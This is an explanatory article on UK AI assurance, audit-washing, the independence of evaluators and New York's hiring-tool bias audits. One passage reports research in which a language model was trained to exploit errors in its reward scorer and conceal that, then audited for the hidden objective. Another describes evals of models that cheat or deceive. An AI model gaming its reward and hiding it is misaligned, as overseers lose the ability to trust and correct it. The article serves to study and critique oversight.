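# Critiques of AI assurance: audit-washing, trust and the limits of testing frontier models

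## What AI assurance means, and how it relates to audits and evals

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. The term is mainly British. Government departments, regulators and think-tanks in the United Kingdom use it for activities ranging from a statistical test of a recruitment tool to a review of how a bank's managers approve new software. Since 2021 the government has tried to turn those activities into an industry. Critics object that this industry may create unearned trust and may sell audit-washing, the use of an inadequate audit to claim safety or legal compliance that it does not establish. Some also doubt that methods made for narrow systems work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These criticisms are hard to judge without clear definitions, because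 people who test frontier models use "audit" and "evals" in ways that an accountant or a procurement officer would not recognise.

Assurance as a service began in accounting, where an outside accountant examines a company's books for shareholders who cannot do so themselves. RTAU's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) applied the idea to AI. It is a blog post from the government body then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU). The post uses the example of a supermarket ready meal. The customer cannot test the meal and the shop mostly does not, so both rely on food standards and on checks at the factory and the farm. Similarly, an employer who buys an off-the-shelf hiring tool relies on standards and earlier checks, as do the applicants, who cannot test the tool themselves.

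In 2021, RTAU described assurance as a set of mechanisms that give third parties grounds to trust a system or an organisation, both on whether it complies with the rules and on how much risk it carries. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in September 2025, describes assurance more briefly as providing "ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". The meaning of "third party" also changed, from the people who needed a reason to trust a system to the firms that sell the checking, which work alongside developers and users who check their own systems.

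The newer wording also favours positive findings a little. In the roadmap's foreword, the minister Feryal Clark called assurance "a means of demonstrating the trustworthiness of AI systems", which only a favourable result can do, whereas measuring trustworthiness can also mean finding very little of it. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which now leads the government's effort to build an assurance profession, was more neutral in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, saying that assurance communicates "whether" systems are trustworthy. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) adopts a more demanding definition from Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald. Under this definition, assurance establishes, repeatedly over a system's life, how far the system does all that it is supposed to do and "nothing it should not do",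 and whether it is lawful, fits the values of the organisation using it and suits the particular setting. The clause about what a system should not do is much the hardest to check, because a tester can list what a vendor has promised but nobody has a complete list of what a system must never do.

### The market and the 2025 roadmap

DSIT estimated that the British AI assurance market contributed £1.01 billion of gross value added (what firms produce, less what they spend on inputs) in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035.

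The roadmap gives two counts of the firms involved: "over 524 companies" in the foreword and "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction. The larger number comes from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) and covers every business that supplies AI assurance goods or services in the UK, whatever else it does: 84 specialised assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 that DSIT labels in-house adopters. DSIT credits the smaller number to the same 2024 analysis, but the figure does not appear in that document, the roadmap doesn't define it, and no combination of the four categories adds up to 161. "UK-based" may mean that it leaves out foreign firms selling in Britain, but that is a guess.

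The 524 firms account for the £1.01 billion, and the 84 specialists account for about £0.36 billion of that, a little over a third. More than four in ten of the 524 build AI themselves, so the total is a poor guide to the number of independent checkers.

DSIT's forecast of £18.8 billion for 2035 needs similar care. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that made the market estimate for DSIT, forecasts £6.53 billion for the same year. It assumes that the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remain. That works out at between 18 and 19 per cent a year. DSIT's forecast requires about 30 per cent a year and depends on Britain removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The roadmap gives no derivation for the higher figure. Both are, in effect, forecasts of sales,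 so the market could reach either figure even if the audits were bad.

DSIT acknowledges that the quality of the AI assurance goods and services on offer "is currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, issues one. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum study in which up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure probably overstates how many tools cause harm because, as DSIT described it a year earlier, it includes tools that only mention a problematic metric as well as those that recommend it or build it in.

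The department weighed three remedies. Professional certification or registration would apply to individuals. Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a procedure for testing a system for bias. Accreditation would apply to a firm, after an assessment of whether it works competently, impartially and consistently.

DSIT gave priority to the people who do assurance, largely because the other two remedies, certifying methods and accrediting firms, rely on technical standards that are still immature. Assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, which makes a method hard to certify, and a certificate might suggest an expert consensus that does not exist. Certification would also fix a procedure while good practice was still changing. Under an earlier cybersecurity scheme, the international Common Criteria, approval took six months to a year on average,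 and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Accrediting firms was difficult because their services vary so much. UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, but DSIT judged such efforts limited in scope.

By contrast, DSIT saw growing demand for an AI assurance profession and had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for cyber security. It still thought a regulated professional body premature, so it proposed a consortium to prepare the ground, with auditing as a likely first specialism because it is relatively mature. The order is defensible, but an auditor's certificate is evidence only of the auditor's competence. Where the field has not agreed which tests reveal a faulty system, a well-qualified auditor can still use a poor test.

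The government announced the consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists among the members UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. Their first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a statement of the information assurers need from the companies they examine. Assurers told DSIT that clients often withhold this information.

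In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department behind the plan. Dunlop reports in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. BCS was then still waiting to hear where the consortium would sit, Penketh writes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, reviewed progress at an event on 28 September. Its *One year on* (2026) describes the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs as still in progress. However, a Centre for AI Measurement had opened under the National Physical Laboratory to develop benchmarks and metrics that would let buyers compare different providers' claims.

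### One hiring tool, tested, audited and assured

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer invites the highest-ranked to interview. A tester writes 1,000 pairs of CVs. The CVs in each pair show equal qualifications, but one has a white British-sounding name and the other a South Asian-sounding name. RTAU took this design from research on discrimination. The tool shortlists 300 of the CVs with white British-sounding names (30 per cent) and 225 of those with South Asian-sounding names (22.5 per cent), so the second rate is 0.75 times the first.

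That is an eval, short for evaluation. It measures what the tool does with certain inputs, and there is no verdict in the number.

An audit needs a criterion to compare the number with. If the vendor's contract promises that no group's shortlisting rate will fall below four fifths of any other group's, a tool with a ratio of 0.75 fails, though it would have passed had the contract promised seven tenths. The criterion could also come from a standard or a law (New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to publish similar ratios). Some criteria don't concern outputs at all, such as whether the vendor records each change to the model or whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking.

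Assurance is the conclusion that somebody then communicates to the people who rely on the tool, together with the grounds for it. Suppose the vendor fixes the tool and a second test yields a ratio of 0.9. An honest statement to the employer might be that this version, on these names and for this type of job, met the contractual ratio; that nobody tested for age or disability; and that the vendor paid the auditor. "Independently audited for bias" is shorter and would look better on a website, but a disabled applicant who read it would believe, without evidence, that the tool was not biased against disabled people.

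The statement can also become outdated. If the vendor updates the model the following week, or the employer starts interviewing only the top 5 per cent, the old ratio may no longer hold. Someone has to notice such changes and order a new test, which is one reason assurance, as described in BCS's *What is AI assurance*, includes documentation and governance processes as well as audits and model evaluations.

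### Evals and auditing in AI safety

Researchers concerned with severe risks from AI would call the CV experiment an eval, but they usually use the word for other kinds of test. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes tests of dangerous capabilities, which could contribute to severe harm, from tests of whether a model is inclined to cause such harm. To test a capability, evaluators might build a practice computer network, give the model some tools and several attempts, and count how often it breaks in. To test a tendency, they put the model in a situation where it could cheat or deceive, and count how often it does. A capability eval concerns what anyone might do with the model, whereas the CV experiment concerned a particular user and a particular job.

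The British government separates assurance from the evaluation of frontier models. DSIT contrasted the AI Security Institute, the state body that studies security risks from advanced AI, with assurance "across the entire AI value chain". British firms also know the terms used in assurance better than those used in frontier evaluation. In DSIT's 2024 research, 94 per cent of firms were familiar with performance testing, and the same share with compliance audits. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke failures, is routine in frontier evaluation, but only 35 per cent of firms were familiar with it.

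"Auditing" is a more confusing term, because AI safety researchers use it in two senses. One is an outside check of a company's safety claims, including whether it ran the tests it reported and whether its security is as good as it says. The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal uses the word this way, which is similar to its meaning in accounting.

The other sense of "audit" is a technical search of a model for objectives that its behaviour does not reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The teams' task was to discover the objective, not to examine a company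 or judge the model against a standard. A developer's own staff often do this kind of audit.

British usage is similarly split. RTAU complained in 2021 that people were using "audit" both for compliance checks and for bias tests that feed a system inputs and observe the outputs. In AI safety, the second would be called an eval. The relationship between auditing and assurance is also unsettled. DSIT treats auditing as one specialism within assurance, whereas the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of British regulators, has treated the terms as near-synonyms, writing that assurance "might also be known as AI auditing and assessment". American standards-setters and British bankers tend to speak of risk management instead. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, conceded that people use "assurance" in "slightly different ways", in a speech covered by O'Sullivan (2026) in *AI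 industry needs to 'professionalise'*.

There is also no agreement on whether an eval becomes an audit when an outsider runs it. It seems better to say that it does only if the outsider also has a criterion to judge the model against. The reverse case is also common, where a developer's own employees test its model against a danger threshold the developer set, so there is a criterion but no independence.

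The confusion matters most when a buyer mistakes an eval for assurance. Suppose a developer reports that its new model could not complete a simulated cyberattack, and a hospital manager looking for software to summarise patient notes takes this as evidence that the model is safe. A test of what an attacker could do with the model is no evidence about whether its summaries will leave out a patient's allergy. The reverse is also a mistake, since a clean bias audit of a hiring tool is no evidence about what an attacker could do with the general-purpose model underneath it.

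It is easier to mistake a tested model for a safe one when the tester is an outside body. When the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, it stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute's evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of safety and that the goal was not to designate any system as "safe". A customer who hears only that a government institute tested a model before its release will not know about these limits.

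## The argument that assurance can create trust without earning it

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool wants to put "independently audited for bias" on its website, and two auditors offer to do the work for the same fee. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 such tools meet a sensible standard. The strict auditor passes exactly those 60. The lenient auditor also passes 35 of the 40 that fall short, because it will agree to test fewer groups of applicants or to leave out the jobs where the tool does worst. If the vendor doesn't know how good its tool is, it has a 60 per cent chance of passing with the strict auditor and a 95 per cent chance with the lenient one. The strict auditor is the better choice only if buyers value its approval at more than 1.58 times the lenient auditor's (0.95 divided by 0.60), and buyers who read only the website can't tell the two apart.

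In an invented example, an employer who picks a tool blindly has a 60 per cent chance of getting a good one. Choosing a tool with a lenient audit's seal raises that chance only to 63 per cent (60 in 95), but an employer who assumes the audit was strict will feel nearly certain that the tool is good. This gap between 63 per cent and near-certainty is what critics mean by unearned trust.

The argument assumes a market in which the client chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine, while the people who rely on the result see the seal but not the work behind it. It also assumes that, as a result, a lenient audit sells at least as well as a strict one.

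The claim that companies choose their own evaluators is the easiest to support. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes test some models, and journalists and academics test products without asking permission. But when a company commissions an audit, it normally does choose the auditor.

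### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) gives the fullest account of where this leads. They compare audit-washing to greenwashing, in that "the audited entity can claim credit without doing the work". They argue that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce, because a company can point to it when somebody complains.

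They think a reader needs to know four things before relying on an audit. The first is *who* did it, including the auditor's qualifications, access to data and ties to the company. The second is *what* the auditor examined, such as the code, the training data or the staff who can overrule the system, and whether this was before or after launch. The third is *why* the audit took place, whether to check compliance with a law or to assure customers that the product works as described. The fourth is *how* the auditor worked and against which standard, since nobody can compare audits without a shared one.

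HireVue, which sells hiring software, did badly on the first two. It advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, and critics then questioned both the auditors' independence and the scope of their work. Anyone who wanted to read the result on HireVue's website had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first, so the seal was public and the work was not. (Goodman and Tréhu call this a second-party audit, because HireVue hired the auditor, and keep "third-party" for auditors who come entirely from outside. The British roadmap calls both third-party.)

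Google's case shows what can go wrong with how assessments are conducted. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to obtain an outside assessment, which measures a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against Google several times, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

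Hired auditors are not always lenient, as Facebook's civil rights audit shows. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors' 89-page final report, published in July 2020, harshly criticised the company's handling of hate speech and of posts by President Trump. But Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change the auditors called for, and nobody could compel it to. Even a company that fails an audit can apparently get some credit for having submitted to it.

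Reputation should also help, since an auditor's approval is worthless if the auditor is known for passing everything. The best evidence that reputation alone is not enough comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a sample of their readings repeated. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. It also relied on readings that a second person could repeat, which many AI audits don't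 provide.

A better objection is that if employers knew they couldn't tell a strict seal from a lenient one, they would discount all seals, and vendors would stop paying for them. Lenient audits can therefore keep selling only if some employers are naive or want the seal for something other than information. For example, a procurement officer might want a defense in case the tool later turns out to discriminate. Even a poor audit would let the officer say that the tool had been audited.

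### Comfort, trust and adoption

In *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of government. Auditors could not inspect all that work directly, so they increasingly checked the organisation's own systems for checking itself. Organisations responded by adding records and procedures, which made them easier to audit but did not necessarily improve their work. Power thought that audits often mainly produced comfort. Because the effects of an audit are so hard to observe, a scandal tends to lead to demands for more auditing and seldom to doubts about auditing itself.

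The European Union's Digital Services Act fits this description closely, at least as Goodman and Tréhu read it in 2022. The largest online platforms must assess the risks they create and submit to an outside audit every year. But the auditor verifies that the platform did the assessment and that its remedies are consistent with its own findings, so a platform that had overlooked its worst risk could pass.

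Power's thesis applies better to certificates for how a company manages its AI than to the test with 1,000 pairs of CVs, which measures the tool itself and can embarrass the vendor. The thesis is also hard to refute, because failed audits seem to confirm it and there is little trace of successful ones, in which the auditor catches a fault early and the vendor quietly fixes it. The thesis is best treated as a reason to ask what an auditor examined directly.

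In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that more targets and audits would cure Britain's supposed crisis of trust, and compared constant checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. In a 2013 talk, *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, she argued that the aim should be more trustworthiness rather than more trust, since people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff had trusted too much. By trustworthiness she meant competence, honesty and reliability. People also need evidence of it, so that they can trust those who deserve it and refuse those who don't. She said one way to provide that evidence is to make yourself vulnerable to the other party, as a shop does when it takes back socks without asking questions.

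Governments often say they want assurance because it should encourage the adoption of AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". The British roadmap also lists, as one reason for assurance, that it should get more organisations to use AI.

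That is not necessarily the confusion O'Neill warned about, since an employer who wrongly distrusts a sound tool also loses something, and good evidence would correct the mistake. But adoption is a flawed measure of success. In the invented market above, the strict auditor puts a seal on 60 tools and the lenient one on 95, so a department that counted sales of audited AI would conclude that the lenient auditor was doing more good. A department aiming for trustworthiness would also have to count the tools vendors repaired and the purchases buyers called off because of an auditor's findings.

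A more radical objection is that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, wrote in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) that only people can be trustworthy, not machines. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued similarly in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that software can't be party to a relationship of trust, and that talk of trusting it lets its makers avoid responsibility. On this view, people can only rely on a machine, as they do on a bridge, though they can trust or distrust its engineers.

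Much of this dispute is about words, since an auditor can replace "trustworthy" with "reliable for this task" and run the same tests. The one practical consequence is that anyone who takes Metzinger and Bryson seriously should want audits of the company as well as the model. A certificate for a tool doesn't show whether the vendor will admit a fault next year, and O'Neill's test of vulnerability only makes sense for someone who can give a refund.

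### Replies from people who would regulate the auditors

Companies pay their financial auditors too, and investors still use the accounts. Defenders of AI auditing reply that the payment is tolerable if the auditor would suffer more from a bad audit than from losing a client. Goodman and Tréhu trace how long financial auditing took to develop safeguards against bad audits. England first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, when auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or set training. American accountants began to regulate themselves around 1900. After the Wall Street crash, laws passed in 1933 and 1934 made audited accounts compulsory for public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, created a body to oversee auditors, and Congress tightened the rules again in 2010. Financial auditors can also be liable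 to regulators and third parties when they miss a misstatement.

Liability could make leniency unprofitable in the hiring example. If one undeserved pass in ten came to light, the lenient auditor would face 3.5 claims for every 100 clients, and a penalty of 29 times its fee for each claim would exceed its entire income. But a court would need to know what a competent audit looks like. Goodman and Tréhu warn that without clear standards, fear of liability could make auditors so cautious that their work is useless. Reform may also come too late, since the big reforms of the past came after investors had lost their money.

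*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues for relying less on auditors with clients. It proposes that researchers, journalists and campaign groups be able to audit systems against a company's wishes, with legal protection and a right of access to what they need. A national incident reporting system would help them choose targets, and an oversight board would accredit auditors. Outsiders have no client, but they have incentives of their own, since an audit that finds nothing gets little attention. The company they audit has a strong reason to expose their errors, whereas nobody involved in a lenient commissioned audit has much reason to expose it. The legal risk to outside auditors in America fell slightly when a federal judge held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the computer fraud law.

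David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that issuing one standard after another is actively harmful because the standards multiply, conflict and go out of date. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods as the technology changes. That would keep the standards current, but the choice of board members would be very important because AI companies employ many of the people who know enough to serve.

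The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers turning AI assurance into a profession. A profession can expel its members, so an auditor could lose more than a client. Expulsion matters less if the auditor can keep working afterwards, and the British consortium's planned code is voluntary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

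Like the Gujarat experiment, two other proposals would stop companies from paying their auditors directly. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pool of industry money and uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model. If payment into the pool were voluntary, companies could threaten to leave, so the law would probably have to require it.

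### The White House Accord

In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Their pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

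Each company must hire its auditor by the end of December but has until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place. An auditor may therefore have no criteria to audit against for some weeks, and the criteria it then uses will be the company's own. When Google passed its privacy assessment, it was also judged against its own criteria.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with work of very different quality. In her example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, may have helped to design the controls it is testing, and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She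 wants the companies to set minimum qualifications, publish their assessors' methods and conflicts, and submit the assessments to independent quality review.

The article makes clear that Desai's firm would gain from such rules. This interest matters less to her point about the omission, which anyone can check against the accord's text, than to her choice of remedy, because accreditation suits firms that already have it. She concedes that assurance professionals, who know about controls and evidence, are not automatically competent to judge a model's capabilities (nor are technical evaluators automatically competent to audit a company). A signatory could currently keep its promise either by hiring an accountancy firm to confirm that a safety team exists or by hiring hackers to attack its newest model.

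### AEF-1 and the dispute over who is independent

*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) already offered a possible definition of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published this standard and checklist in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Staff of METR, another evaluation group, contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

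AEF-1 covers an evaluator's access to the model, its conflicts of interest, its freedom to choose methods and draw conclusions, and what it publishes. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, has explained how it applies these terms. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. Some companies cover its costs and others pay nothing; it discloses which, and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

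A company can still choose and pay its evaluator under these terms, but outsiders can see much more of the work. AEF-1 therefore mainly addresses the problem of public seals of approval based on audits that outsiders can't inspect.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the evaluators are not independent to begin with. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation groups, and staff move between all three. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies. He also borrows METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

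People involved in the project answered him by pointing to AEF-1. He read it and replied on 3 December with a list of five gaps (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

Bak-Coleman's clearest point is that the checklist's question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" misses people who left the company last month, have just finished consulting for it or are waiting for an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. He found that a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of Anthropic, while the answer to the checklist question was "No".

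That answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. The section of AEF-1 that he quotes also includes a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which on any normal reading covers a pending job offer. The gap he found is therefore larger in the checklist's questions than in the duty to disclose. It is still worth closing, because people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. He also cites a former OpenAI employee who is credited on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

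Another gap in AEF-1 concerns competitors. The standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but on Bak-Coleman's reading that clause doesn't cover control by a rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, had already set a stricter condition for evaluators that work inside AI companies. They should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, or have other significant business with them. That would rule out control by a rival, and perhaps a large enough investment. But the letter is not part of AEF-1, and the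 simplest fix would be to add the condition to the standard.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it has no remedy for a company's power over future access. The last problem is the most serious because it remains even when the company doesn't pay the evaluator. An evaluator that wants to be let in again has much the same reason to be agreeable as an auditor that wants to be rehired. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment at Anthropic, only free use of the company's models. But METR worked there with Anthropic's permission, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic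 had the right to redact non-public information.

Personal ties may matter as much. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is no real check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there and because the two groups are socially close. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He suggests that an accountant that close to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR has committed to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on contracts for this kind of work, recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with the company, although that is difficult while so few people can do the job.

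It is less clear how all these ties bias evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does most good. Many in the movement fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. A donor with those fears might welcome an alarming report, while a donor with shares in the company might not, and some donors have both the fears and the shares. Disclosing these ties lets readers allow for them, but it can't help an evaluator regain access to a company that has refused it. That would take a legal right of access, which a voluntary accord doesn't create.

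## What studies of audits of deployed systems found

If the argument about unearned trust is right, audits that companies commission should often be weak, and people should trust audited products more than the audits justify. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on the first prediction and much less on the second.

### Facebook and Google

Google passed its privacy assessment while courts were ruling against it. This single case doesn't show how often that happens. It also doesn't prove that the assessor was dishonest, because a company can meet modest goals it set for itself and still break the law. The German Marshall Fund paper credits the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle with showing that success in these assessments has little to do with good privacy practice. If so, the problem is the criterion for passing and not just one assessor's work.

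Facebook's civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020 was severe but not binding. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the audit with the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final report covered only the United States and contained no firm commitments from Facebook. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, called it "a road map without a vehicle". In 2021, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revived many of the same criticisms, and Murphy wrote that the crisis had overshadowed the audit's real achievements. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the audit achieved, because nobody knows what Facebook would have done without it.

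### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its accompanying rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. This is the same calculation as in the test with paired CVs. If a tool selects 50 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The auditor also calculates the ratio for each racial group and each combination of race and sex.

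For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss large disparities among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of those are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

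Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.6 does not count as a fail. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb from elsewhere in employment law. According to guidance from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers do not have to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law's "bias audit" is therefore closer to an eval that the employer has to publish.

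The only ratio below 0.8 in the city's own worked example is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 17 applied. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The 17 women are under 1 per cent of the example's 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could lawfully omit their ratio. Leaving out small groups has some statistical justification, because one selection can change their ratios a lot. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90.

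For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool.

The study does not show that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same product and only one of them might need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. But an outsider could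 not tell an exempt employer from one that had never heard of the law, or one that had commissioned an audit and disliked the result. The study's title refers to this problem.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair, or employers may be publishing the good results and withholding the bad ones. Auditors interviewed for a companion study favoured the second explanation, according to *Null Compliance*. They said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise withholding a bad result, because a low ratio on a public website is evidence for a discrimination suit, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day.

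The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 people who worked in the New York system. They said it was very difficult to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The study also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies thought their tools were exempt. Interviews can reveal motives that published documents don't, but 16 people are not a representative sample, and those who sell audits have some interest in saying that the tools need auditing.

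Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 audits they could find that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is partly compatible with the earlier study's finding of nine low ratios in 386. An audit that follows the city's example contains 23 ratios, so if low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about four in ten such audits would contain at least one.

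A more damaging finding is that in 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculation leaves those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and another 25 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 in 125 and the ratio 0.64. If all 25 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.04. When Gerchick and colleagues worked out such bounds for the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that this is an extreme assumption, and that the figure would be 28 per cent if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

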